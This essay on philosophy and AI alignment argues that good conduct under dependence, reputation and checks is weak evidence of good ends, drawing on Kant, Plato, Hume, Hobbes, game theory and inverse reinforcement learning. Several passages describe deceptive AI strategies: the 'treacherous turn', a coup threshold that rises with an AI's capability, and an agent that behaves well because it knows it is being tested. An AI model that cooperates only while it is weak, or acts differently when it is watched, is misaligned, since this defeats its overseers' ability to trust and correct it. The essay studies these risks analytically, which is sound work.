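# Mistaking Cooperation Under Constraint for Good Ends

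## Good conduct and good ends

People often judge what someone cares about by how that person behaves, but this can go wrong when the person has other reasons to behave well, such as needing other people's help or fearing punishment. The philosopher Immanuel Kant gave the standard example in 1785. A shopkeeper charges every customer the same fair price, so that even a child can buy from him safely, because honesty keeps his customers. Someone who saw only his fair dealing could wrongly conclude that he values honesty for its own sake.

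Velleman, writing on Kant's *Groundwork*, compares two shopkeepers. One gives correct change because he wants to attract more customers. The other would rather shortchange people and refrains only because it would be wrong. Both give correct change, so their different motives would show only if honesty stopped attracting customers. The first shopkeeper would then have no reason to be honest, while the second would have the same reason as before.

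Kant held in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysics of Morals* (an older English title for the *Groundwork*) that experience can never establish with complete certainty even one case of someone acting from duty alone. He thought self-examination does not help much, because a hidden impulse of self-love may have caused the act while the person takes credit for a nobler motive. Kant's claim is about certainty, while the dispute over capable people and machines is mostly about likelihood. Some conduct may still make good motives much more likely than other conduct does.

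### Ends and constraints

A *final end* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental end* is something it wants only because it serves another end. Writers on AI usually say "goal" where philosophers say "end". Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* gives the example of money, which people want for what it buys. For the shopkeeper who wants customers, fair dealing is an instrumental end.

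A *good end* is a final end that includes the welfare of others or doing right by them. The dutiful shopkeeper has one, even though he would enjoy cheating people. An *indifferent end* gives others no weight but involves no wish to harm them. A man who cares only about completing his stamp collection has an indifferent end. He may be charming to a dealer who owns a rare stamp, and he comes into conflict with people only when they stand between him and the stamp. Something valued as a means can also become a final end over time, as when a trader who took up honesty for profit comes to value it for its own sake.

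A *constraint* is a feature of an agent's situation that prevents bad conduct or makes it harmful to the agent. One kind is dependence, where the agent needs things that other people will supply only if they are willing. Another is reputation, where people hear how the agent behaved and treat it accordingly. The third is checks, where someone has the power to stop or punish the agent, such as a court or an inspector who tests a shop's scales. An ordinary shopkeeper is under all three, which is part of why his honesty is so hard to interpret.

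Older writers use "dependence" in a different sense. Adam Smith, in his *Lectures On Jurisprudence* (Online Library of Liberty), thought that nothing corrupted people so much as dependency. He had in mind the servants of the Paris nobility, whose masters often dismissed them with no other way to live, so they took to crime. Those servants relied on one man's favour and had nothing to lose when it ended. Smith's brewer and baker depend on others as the shopkeeper does. They serve their customers out of self-love, because they want something in return and have to keep earning it.

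*Instrumental cooperation* is cooperation that lasts only while it serves an agent's other ends. An observer is under the *illusion of good ends* when they credit an agent with good ends because of conduct that its constraints would explain.

### The ring of Gyges

One way to find out what an agent's ends are would be to remove its constraints. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells a story in which magic does this. He is presenting the view that people act justly only because they lack the power to do wrong. He does not accept this view and wants Socrates to show him what is wrong with it.

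A shepherd serving the king of Lydia climbs into a chasm after an earthquake and takes a gold ring from a corpse's finger. Later, sitting with the other shepherds, he happens to turn the bezel towards his palm, and they begin to talk about him as if he had left. He experiments until he is sure the ring makes him invisible. Then he gets himself included in the party that reports to the king, seduces the queen, murders the king with her help and seizes the throne.

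Glaucon next supposes that two such rings exist, and gives one to a just man and the other to an unjust man. According to the view he is presenting, nobody would have the strength of will to resist taking other people's property, so the two men would act the same way. If someone did resist, people would privately think him an idiot but praise him in public, because they are afraid of being wronged themselves.

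The ring removes the constraints of reputation and punishment. It also makes the wearer much less dependent on others, since a man who can take what he likes from the market has less need to stay on good terms with the stallholders. His final ends stay the same, so the ring provides a clean test of what an agent would do if nobody could see or punish it. Glaucon treats the two men's behaviour as strong evidence that nobody is just of his own free will, but he has only imagined that behaviour, so the test's result has to come from outside the story.

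Some ancient philosophers complained that the story of Gyges, whose ring made him invisible, was fiction. In a passage of *De Officiis* that the website EpicureanFriends reproduces in translation, Cicero replied that no such ring could exist, but that he was asking what they would do if it did. He thought that people who say they would take whatever profited them confess to being criminals, and that people who say they would refrain concede that wrongdoing is something to avoid for its own sake. This argument relies on honest answers, but anyone with a reputation to protect has a reason to say he would refrain, so the answers are themselves given under constraint.

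### Intelligence and final ends

The ring does not make the shepherd more intelligent. Whether greater intelligence would improve an agent's ends is a separate question, and most discussion of it starts from the *orthogonality thesis*. Bostrom (2012) named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final end. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and the choice of means. A machine could be very good at all three and have no final end except counting the grains of sand on a particular beach. Kant had made a similar point about human skill. A physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing one are equally good as instructions, because each set achieves its purpose.

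The thesis has exceptions. For instance, an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid may not remain intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. He defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final ends, as long as the ends are not unmanageably complex and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues in part that anyone who denies this must accept that, for some end, a human society would be bound to fail to build an efficient machine with that end, even with a million years, vast resources and a strong desire to build it.

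A footnote in Armstrong's paper connects the thesis with the shopkeeper. Armstrong writes that an AI skilled in cooperation would drop it if cooperation no longer served its purpose. Cooperation is useful for nearly any end, so a capable agent with indifferent ends has good reason to become skilled at it. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Orthogonality Thesis* with an imagined machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If being nice for now will lead to more paperclips, the machine can work that out as well as anyone and act on it without valuing niceness. This leads to the worry about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough.

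Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible and implies nothing about how easy any particular combination of intelligence and goals would be to build. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states that being very capable does not guarantee that a system has any particular final goal, including human welfare. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people slide from this claim of possibility to a much stronger one, that intelligence and motives have almost nothing to do with each other. The objection seems fair. A tall person can be light, but height still predicts weight. Similarly, the orthogonality thesis could be true even if intelligent agents nearly always had good ends.

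Some philosophers deny even the possibility claim, or hold views that seem to rule it out. Alan Gewirth argued that agents contradict themselves unless they respect the freedom and well-being of other agents, and Armstrong reports that the researcher A. Kornai has used this as a starting point for work on AI morality. Others combine moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, with the claim that grasping such a truth is enough to motivate an agent. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), name Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau among those who think moral reasons motivate in this way. If both are right, a superintelligent machine would presumably discover the moral truths and act on them. *Against Coercion* (2026) is more cautious, and says that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical ones are, there is a decent chance that humans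 and AI will come to share values.

In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that moral judgement and motivation necessarily go together. Probably fewer hold both, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Dung answers that internalism is a view about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist could say that it had never really made the judgement, but the killings would still have happened.

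*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis, arguing that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. That may be right, but an organism's needs might not include anyone else's welfare, so the values that come with its intelligence might not be good ones.

### From clever people to clever machines

Many people who expect intelligent machines to be good probably do not get there through metaethics. They have a shorter route, which starts from the capable people and institutions they know:

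1. The capable agents that people know mostly behave well.
2. So those agents have good ends.
3. So intelligence tends to bring good ends with it.
4. So intelligent machines will have good ends.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar argument in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023). He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them, and points out that most leading scientists of the 1930s and 1940s despised Nazism. He grants that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but doubts that this would happen without some effort to separate intelligence from goals. He calls this position the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". His conclusion is weaker than the last line of the list, since he still puts the chance that the AI race plays a central part in human extinction at around 2%.

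Experiments also provide some evidence that people infer goodness from intelligence in machines. Myers and Everett ran nine pre-registered studies with 3,895 participants. In two of the pilot studies, participants rated an AI comparable to current models, then read about a breakthrough that rapidly increased either its intelligence or its morality. Those who read about the gain in intelligence afterwards rated the AI as more moral, but also as more dangerous. Myers and Everett accept that more capable systems currently tend to match human moral intuitions better, and they credit this largely to deliberate safety training. Someone who trusts a system because it is clever may therefore be roughly right today, but for a reason that would not apply to a clever system without that training.

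Each inference in the list is open to doubt. Clever people might owe their good ends mostly to their upbringing rather than their intelligence. And what is true of people may not be true of machines. Bostrom observes that human minds form a small, tight cluster among all possible minds, and that a member of a social species might well care about loyalty or reputation, while an artificial mind need not. But the error may come earlier, in inferring good ends from good conduct.

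A *debunking explanation* explains why people hold a belief without assuming that the belief is true. In the explanation at issue here, capable agents behave well largely because they depend on others, have reputations to protect and face checks, and they would behave much the same even if their final ends were indifferent. Observers see the good conduct, overlook the constraints and conclude that the agents' ends are good, as they would even if the ends were not.

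Smith gave an explanation of this form for the honesty of merchants. He thought the Dutch were the most faithful to their word in Europe, followed at some distance by the English and then the Scots. He attributed the difference to self-interest rather than to national character, as some people did. He took self-interest to be as strong in an Englishman as in a Dutchman. A dealer who makes perhaps twenty contracts a day would lose more by merely appearing to cheat than he could gain from any one fraud. Smith says ambassadors are much less honest because nations negotiate with one another only two or three times a century, and a single fraud may gain them more than they lose from a bad reputation.

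Smith offers these comparisons as general observation, without figures, and they do not rule out that long practice in trade makes people honest at heart. The explanation can still be tested, because it predicts that people of any nationality will be less honest where dealings are rare.

Even if the debunking explanation succeeds completely, it does not show that capable agents have bad ends. It only removes a reason to think their ends are good. Smith's argument is compatible with many Dutch merchants having cared about their customers and being willing to deal fairly with a stranger they never expected to meet again. Similarly, when the customers of Kant's shopkeeper realise that he would lose their trade by cheating, they learn nothing bad about him. They are left with roughly the opinion of his motives they would have had before seeing him give change.

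## How dependence, reputation and checks produce good conduct

The debunking explanation depends on the claim that agents with indifferent ends would behave well under ordinary constraints. This claim can be tested with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, because game theory makes no assumptions about what the players want. A payoff measures only how well an outcome serves a player's own ends, which could be stamps, paperclips or other people's happiness. For example, the man who cares only about completing his stamp collection might exchange stamps by post with a dealer who is just as indifferent to him.

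### Dependence

In each exchange, the collector and the dealer can each send the stamp they promised or a forgery. The table gives the collector's payoffs, and the dealer's are the same.

| | Dealer is honest | Dealer cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Collector is honest | 3 | 0 |
| Collector cheats | 5 | 1 |

If they trade only once, the collector does better by cheating, whatever the dealer does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. The same is true of the dealer. So both cheat and get 1, although each could have had 3. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each man needs something only the other can supply, but in a single exchange this need does not make either of them honest.

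Having one party act first does not secure cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an early example from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, about two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each needs the other's help with the harvest, and neither feels any kindness for the other. If the neighbour helped on the first day, the farmer whose corn ripens first would have no reason to return the favour on the second. The neighbour foresees this and does not help, so both lose their harvests.

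Repetition can change the result. Suppose that after each exchange there is a probability *p*, the *continuation probability*, that the two men will trade again. Suppose also that the dealer is honest until the collector cheats him once, and then cheats in every later exchange. The collector's expected totals are:

- if he is always honest: 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + … = 3/(1 − *p*)
- if he cheats now: 5 + *p* + *p*² + … = 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*)

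In the second case the collector goes on cheating as well, because against a dealer who always cheats he gets 1 by cheating and 0 by being honest. Honesty does at least as well as cheating when 3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *p* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*p*, so the condition is

*p* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

He cannot do better by waiting and cheating later, because as long as he has been honest, he faces the same choice in every exchange.

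If the continuation probability is 0.75, honesty is worth 12 to the collector and cheating is worth 8. If it is 0.25, honesty is worth 4 and cheating about 5.33. His ends are the same in both cases, but he would pass for an honest man in the first and become a forger in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people sometimes use the same reasoning to explain why villagers are more courteous than city dwellers and why customers tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones.

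The 1 in the formula is what the collector gets once the dealer has stopped cooperating, so it reflects how badly he needs the dealer. If he could get 2 by adding to his collection in other ways, the continuation probability would have to be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or about 0.67. As this fallback approaches 3, the required probability approaches 1. An agent can therefore become less trustworthy by becoming more self-sufficient, even if what it wants hasn't changed.

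Even a high continuation probability does not guarantee cooperation, because the collector should still cheat a dealer who always cheats. But cooperation can survive with partners less harsh than the one in the example. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play the repeated game against one another. The winner was *tit for tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. The eight programs that were never the first to betray took the top eight places. None of these programs cared about its opponents, so considerate conduct can be a winning strategy even for players without good ends.

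### The last round

The collector's honesty depends on another exchange always being possible. Suppose instead that both men know there will be exactly ten exchanges. Neither has any reason to be honest in the tenth, since nothing comes after it. Both will cheat in the tenth whatever happens in the ninth, so they have no reason to be honest in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to the eighth, and so on back to the first. This is called *backward induction*.

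Some philosophers have pointed out that the argument needs only a known upper limit on the number of rounds. It would then seem to apply even to an ordinary shop. A shopkeeper cannot make more than one sale a second and will not live for a thousand years, so he and a given customer cannot do business more than a trillion times. If both know this, honesty should break down at the trillionth sale and, reasoning backward, at every earlier one, including today's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the argument requires knowledge that people do not have. Each would have to calculate the exact day on which future trade becomes too unlikely to matter, and expect the other to have made the same calculation.

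That reply has mathematical support. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible with only a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds. Common knowledge means that both players know the number, both know that they both know it, and so on. In practice, people who know the length of a long game behave much as they do when the length is uncertain, until the last few rounds.

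### Reputation

So far only the dealer has punished the collector for cheating. If other dealers hear about it, he could lose their trade as well, including that of people he has never met. Cheating then pays when

gain from cheating > chance that others find out × value of the trade he would lose.

A merchant who would gain £100 from a forgery, but lose £2,000 of future trade if others found out, is better off staying honest as long as the chance of discovery is above 5%. This calculation also fits Adam Smith's contrast between honest merchants and less honest ambassadors.

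The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in Part I of *Leviathan* (1651), considered a character he called the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever this benefits him. Hobbes replied that everyone needs allies, because nobody can protect himself alone. A man who breaks his agreements shows his allies that he thinks it reasonable to deceive them, so they will keep him only by mistake, and he cannot count on that. If he gets away with it, he was merely lucky, because as far as he could foresee, the act tended towards his destruction.

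This reply works well against a man whose allies find out what he has done, but not against one who cheats in secret. Hume described such a man a century later in his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. His "sensible knave" agrees that honesty is generally the best policy and follows the rule nearly all the time, breaking it only when a fraud would gain him a lot without noticeably damaging society. In terms of the formula, he cheats only when the chance of discovery is low enough.

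Hume admitted that it would be hard to find an answer that satisfied someone who thought this way. He did point out that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation and in secret tend to give in to some tempting opportunity and lose all future trust. That is a good warning to a knave who judges risks badly, but a more capable one would make the mistake less often. Hume also answered that honest people value their peace of mind and have an aversion to treachery that no profit can outweigh. This may well be true, but such people already have an end that rules out cheating. Hume seems to accept that only the agent's ends can prevent a fraud that is both profitable and safe.

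Reputation can also sustain cooperation in a game that both players know will end. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) changed one assumption of the backward induction argument. One player is selfish, but his opponent thinks there is a small chance that he can only play tit for tat. Suppose the collector is the selfish player, the dealer puts this chance at 10%, and both know how many exchanges there will be.

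If the collector cheats a dealer who has just been honest, the dealer learns that the collector is selfish, because a tit-for-tat player would never do that. Backward induction then applies, and both men cheat until the end. If the collector keeps imitating a tit-for-tat player, the dealer learns nothing and still thinks there is a 10% chance that he is one. The gain from cheating stays the same throughout the game, but the dealer's uncertainty is worth more to the collector when more exchanges are left, so he does better to keep up the imitation while many remain.

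Kreps and his co-authors set the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1 and for mutual betrayal at 0. A player who betrays a cooperator gets *a*, which is more than 1, and the cooperator gets *b*, which is less than 0. A player who reveals that he is selfish gets at most *a* in that round and nothing afterwards. They compared this with the least he can expect from carrying on the imitation, and found that he will certainly carry it on while more than

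(2*a* − 4*b* + 2*q*)/*q*

rounds remain, where *q* is the chance his opponent gives to his being a tit-for-tat player. If *a* is 1.5, *b* is −1 and *q* is 10%, this comes to 72 rounds. If *q* is only 1%, it comes to 702. The bound is loose, so cooperation may continue much closer to the end than these figures suggest.

The number of rounds in which anyone betrays has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game, so in a very long game the players cooperate in nearly every round. The betrayals come mostly near the end, when too few rounds remain for a reputation to be worth protecting. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model in experiments and concluded that it seems to predict behaviour well.

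The cooperation can continue even if the dealer knows that the collector is selfish, as long as the collector is not sure that the dealer knows. The collector keeps up the act in the hope of deceiving him, and the dealer pretends to believe it because he also gains from the cooperation. An outsider who watched them trade for years could easily think that they trusted each other.

In a second model, Kreps and colleagues replaced the tit-for-tat player with one whose motive is closer to a good one. Each player thinks there is a small chance that the other enjoys returning cooperation enough to prefer it to betrayal. This model has some equilibria in which cooperation never starts, but in others it can again last until the final few rounds, even between two selfish players, because each thinks the other might be sincere. A few sincere people could in this way improve the conduct of many others,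 who would then be hard to tell apart from them.

### Checks

Checks can restrain even an agent that no longer needs anyone's goodwill. Consider a general who can either serve the government or attempt a coup. Serving is worth 20 to him. A coup is worth 100 if it succeeds and −50 if it fails. If *s* is the chance of success, the expected value of a coup is

100*s* − 50(1 − *s*) = 150*s* − 50.

This is more than 20 only when *s* is above 70/150, or about 0.47. At a 10% chance of success the coup is worth −35 to him, so he serves. At 40% it is worth 10, which is still less than he gains by serving. At 50% it is worth 25, and he attempts it. He could serve with perfect loyalty for decades and then attempt a coup within a week if an ally raised his chances from 40% to 50%.

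Suppose a second general places no value on holding power. A successful coup is worth 0 to him and a failed one −50, so the expected value of an attempt is −50(1 − *s*). This is never more than 0, and serving is worth 20, so he serves however likely a coup is to succeed. The two generals behave identically until the chance of success reaches 0.47. The second need not have good ends, since he may only want a quiet life. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI system whose chance of success grew with its abilities.

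A government could try to keep the first general loyal by raising the penalty for failure. If a failed coup were worth −200 to him, he would serve until the chance of success passed about 0.73. But even a severe penalty stops deterring him as success approaches certainty, because he would suffer it only if the coup failed. Making service more rewarding does not have this weakness. With the original penalty, if serving were worth 50, the threshold would be about 0.67, and if it were worth more than 100, he would serve even when he was certain to succeed. Few governments, however, could offer a general more than he would get by taking over the country.

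Hobbes's Foole raises this case too. He thinks breaking faith is most clearly reasonable when the prize, as a kingdom might, would make a man safe from other people's blame and even their power. Hobbes answered that rebellion is unreasonable because the rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed, even if he happens to. He added that a successful rebel teaches others to take power from him in the same way. The first answer puts the chance of success below the threshold. The second lowers the value of the prize, which raises the threshold. Neither gives a reason to refrain to someone who can expect to win and keep the prize, although Hobbes may have been right that there were few such people.

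Hobbes distinguished this kind of obedience from good character. He wrote that an unrighteous man remains unrighteous even when fear keeps him from doing wrong, because the apparent benefit to himself governs his will, rather than justice.

Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans, so much weaker in body and mind that they could not resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He thought we would owe them gentle treatment out of humanity, but that the rules of justice and property would not apply to them. Those rules exist because they are useful to people who can help and hurt one another, and in this case they would do nothing for the stronger side. The creatures would have to give up whatever we wanted, and only our compassion and kindness would restrain us.

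Hume thought humans already stood in this position towards animals. He also wrote that Europeans' great superiority over the people he called "barbarous Indians" had tempted them to think they stood in the same position towards them, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. In these cases the weaker side cannot punish the stronger or usefully withdraw its cooperation, so how it fares depends almost entirely on the stronger side's ends. Hume's claim is about where rules of justice come from. Many philosophers would say the creatures have rights anyway, but even then the creatures could not enforce them.

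### Gauthier's attempt to make cooperation rational in itself

The philosopher David Gauthier hoped to give the sensible knave a better answer than Hume had, by showing that keeping an agreement can be rational even when a person would gain by breaking it and nobody could punish them. John Rawls had used principles of rational choice to build a theory of justice, but Gauthier, in *The Incompleat Egoist*, set out to make moral theory part of the theory of rational choice. He developed the argument most fully in *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

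Gauthier compared two dispositions. A *straightforward maximizer* always does whatever best serves her ends at the time. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates on fair terms with people she expects to do the same, even when she could gain more by betraying them. Suppose such people meet for a single exchange of stamps, with the payoffs given earlier, and everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Two constrained maximizers cooperate and get 3 each. A straightforward maximizer gets only 1, because nobody will cooperate with her. Someone with indifferent ends would therefore choose to be a constrained maximizer, if she could. Gauthier concluded that if it is rational to have this disposition, it is also rational to act on it.

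MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, objected to the last step. Suppose the other person has to move first and has already cooperated. The disposition has then served its purpose, and the agent would gain by dropping it and cheating. If she cannot drop it because it works like a reflex or a strong habit, she will cooperate, but MacIntosh denied that this is a free and rational choice. In his view, she has rationally arranged to behave irrationally later.

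MacIntosh preferred another reading, on which a constrained maximizer has acquired an intrinsic preference for cooperating with people who share that preference, strong enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. Her cooperation is then free and rational, but it no longer constrains the pursuit of her ends, because cooperating with such people has become one of them. If this is right, Gauthier has given agents with indifferent ends a reason to acquire better ones, at least towards people who can tell whether they have done so. He has not shown that they would keep their agreements without such a change.

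The philosopher Peter Danielson tested these ideas with computer programs that could read one another before deciding how to play. His approximation to a constrained maximizer cooperated with copies of itself and with programs that always cooperated, and it betrayed programs that always betrayed. A second program, following a rule he called *reciprocal cooperation*, cooperated only with opponents that would cooperate if it did and betray it if it didn't. It did just as well against copies of itself, and better against programs that always cooperated, because it betrayed them. Indifferent ends give an agent no reason to be fair to someone who will cooperate regardless. With the stamp payoffs, the second program would earn 5 against such an opponent, where the constrained maximizer would earn 3.

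People cannot read one another as Danielson's programs could. Gauthier's argument assumes only that people are "translucent", meaning that others can often tell what they are like but are sometimes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals, because they may have to deliberate in public before they act.

Suppose an agent meets a constrained maximizer who judges her disposition correctly with probability *d*. If the agent is also a constrained maximizer, she gets 3 when her partner recognises this. When her partner misjudges her and refuses to cooperate, she foresees the refusal, refuses too and gets 1. Her expected payoff is 3*d* + (1 − *d*), or 1 + 2*d*. A straightforward maximizer gets 1 when her partner recognises her and 5 when her partner is fooled, so her expected payoff is *d* + 5(1 − *d*), or 5 − 4*d*. The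 constrained maximizer does better only when *d* is above two thirds. If partners are right 90% of the time, she gets 2.8 on average and the straightforward maximizer gets 1.4.

The partner in this calculation follows a fixed rule and never considers whether another would serve her better. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) argued that Gauthier's own reasoning is similarly limited, because it applies only to a single agent joining a population of simple rule-followers and fails when everyone chooses a disposition strategically. If he is right, constrained maximization may not be the rational choice even for an agent whose disposition others can easily read.

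Gauthier's reply is weaker if others cannot read the agent's motives at all. If her partners can only guess, *d* is 0.5, and she expects 2 as a constrained maximizer and 3 as a straightforward one. If she can fake sincerity so well that everyone believes her, she gets 3 by being sincere and 5 by pretending. If her partners refuse to cooperate because they know they cannot read her, she gets 1 with either disposition. She does not gain by becoming a constrained maximizer in any of these cases. Her partners would be safer relying on the prospect of future trade, on her reputation or on someone with the power to punish her.

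## What good conduct under constraint tells an observer

Someone who trades with the stamp collector can rely on his constraints and ignore his motives. But to predict how he would behave without those constraints, an observer has to infer what he wants, usually from how he behaved under them. That behavior is evidence of good ends only to the extent that a man with indifferent ends would have behaved differently.

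### Likelihood ratios

A *likelihood ratio* measures how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. By Bayes' theorem, an observer should multiply the odds of a hypothesis by this ratio after making the observation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, epistemologists and logicians have recently studied this approach to evidence more than any other. Roche's *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure* reports Zalabardo's argument that the likelihood ratio is the only adequate measure of support among the four he considered.

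Suppose an observer thinks Kant's shopkeeper is equally likely to have good or indifferent ends. The shopkeeper has regular customers and a reputation to protect, so he would nearly always give correct change in either case. Suppose the chance is 0.98 if his ends are good and 0.95 if they are indifferent. The likelihood ratio is then 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, so seeing him give correct change raises the probability that his ends are good only from 0.50 to about 0.51.

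Now suppose a stranger leaves a banknote on the counter and drives away, and the shopkeeper is sure that nobody will ever know what he does with it. Suppose also that he would try to return it with probability 0.9 if his ends are good and 0.2 if they are indifferent. The likelihood ratio is now 4.5, so an observer who found out that he had tried to return it should raise the probability that his ends are good from 0.50 to about 0.82.

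| What the observer learns | Chance if ends are good | Chance if ends are indifferent | Likelihood ratio | Probability of good ends, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He gives correct change | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| He gives too little change | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| He tries to return the banknote | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| He keeps the banknote | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.11 |

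These invented figures show how a constraint can hide an agent's ends. The constraint gives both kinds of shopkeeper a reason to behave well, but it changes the indifferent one's behavior much more, so the two become hard to tell apart. An observer under the illusion of good ends sees conduct with a ratio of 1.03 and treats it as if the ratio were 4.5.

### Long records

People often trust an agent because it has a long record of good conduct. If a shopkeeper with good ends were honest in 98% of sales and an indifferent one in 95%, and each sale were independent evidence, the chance of a hundred honest sales in a row would be about 13% for the good shopkeeper and 0.6% for the indifferent one. Such a record would multiply the odds of good ends by about 22, raising their probability from 0.5 to about 0.96.

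This multiplication is valid only if the sales are independent given his ends, meaning that someone who already knew his ends could learn nothing about the next sale from the previous ones. That is unlikely for a shopkeeper. If he is honest on Monday because he would lose the neighbourhood's business by cheating, he has the same reason to be honest on Tuesday.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that his customers count their change so carefully that he never shortchanges them, whatever his ends. Otherwise they are lax, and he gives correct change 80% of the time if his ends are good and 50% of the time if they are indifferent. For a single sale, the probabilities of correct change are still 0.98 and 0.95. But over many sales the result is very different. The probability that his ends are good peaks at just over 0.51 after three honest sales, then falls back to 0.50 by the hundredth. This is because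 a hundred honest sales in a row make it almost certain that the customers are careful, in which case he would give correct change whatever his ends.

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) studied this effect in archaeology, legal evidence and the tests that cryptographers use to find prime numbers. In each case, a single systemic failure could make all the observations agree, so confidence can fall as the evidence seems to get stronger. They found that even a low rate of such failures makes high confidence very hard to reach. Some analyses of the prime number tests had ignored these failures and understated the rate of one kind of error by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

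A record of good conduct under several different constraints is stronger evidence of good ends than an equally long record under one. If a shopkeeper is honest with his regulars, with tourists who will never come back and with children who cannot count, fear of losing local trade does not explain all of his honesty. An observer who still thought he was indifferent to treating customers fairly would need a separate explanation for each case.

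### Inferring goals from behaviour

Computer scientists have studied a harder version of the observer's problem, with more than two possible goals. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer tries to recover an agent's goals from its behaviour, in the form of a *reward function* that gives each state of the world a number for how much the agent wants it for its own sake. Economists have worked on almost the same problem for decades, for instance to infer workers' preferences from the jobs they choose. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that standard models from the two fields are equivalent under matching assumptions.

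Ng and Russell introduced the computer science version in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and found that a large set of reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Their basic theorem covers an agent that moves among a finite number of states and always acts in the best way for its ends. The observer knows how the environment works and what the agent would do in every state. Let *R* list the rewards of the states. Let *P* be the table of chances of moving from each state to each other state when the agent acts as it does, and *Q* the same table for some other action. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the agent gives to a reward one step later. The rewards fit the behaviour exactly when, for every other action,

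(*P* − *Q*)(*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0,

where *I* is the identity matrix. The part (*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹*R* is the total value to the agent of being in each state, including whatever that state leads to later. The condition is therefore that, in every state, what the agent does leads somewhere at least as valuable as anything else it could have done.

An agent can behave the same way whether it wants a state for its own sake or only for what comes next, because total value combines the two. Setting every reward to zero is also consistent with the observed behaviour, since an agent that wants nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another.

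Constraints widen the range of ends that fit. Take the merchant who stood to gain £100 from a forgery and lose £2,000 of trade if others found out, and let *h* be the value in pounds that he puts on being honest for its own sake, which is negative if he enjoys cheating. He stays honest when

*h* + 2,000 × chance of discovery ≥ 100.

If the chance of discovery is 50%, his honesty shows only that *h*, the value in pounds he places on honesty for its own sake, is at least −900. He may love honesty, be indifferent to it, or enjoy deceit enough to value it at up to £900. If the chance of discovery is 1%, his honesty shows that *h* is at least 80, so he must value honesty for its own sake.

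An observer who thinks nobody could ever catch the merchant will infer from his honesty that he values it at £100 or more, even if he was honest only because he feared discovery. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travellers' preferences from their routes and activities, warns more generally that when a model leaves out part of an agent's situation, the reward it infers can reflect the agent's constraints as well as their preferences.

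An observer who can change the environment can resolve some of the ambiguity. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to one square, *x*. The agent might want only *x*, or it might also want, less strongly, a second square, *y*, on the way. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one of their mazes, the agent goes to *y* instead of *x* when *y* is at most four steps away and *x* is at least eleven.

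Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could freely rearrange the environment could recover the agent's rewards to any chosen accuracy, apart from their units and zero point. The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The experimenter first finds the agent's best and worst states by offering it direct choices, then offers it each remaining state for certain against a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent switches. One fixed environment can be much less informative. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid where one square was worth 10 to the agent and five were worth 1, even the best estimate from a single maze was typically wrong by more than 5 for at least one square.

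This is encouraging for anyone who can watch an agent both with and without its constraints. But the proof assumes that the agent does what is best for it in each maze separately. An agent that knew the experimenter would use the results to decide how far to trust it would be in a larger maze that included the experimenter, so it would still have a reason to behave well after the inner walls were moved.

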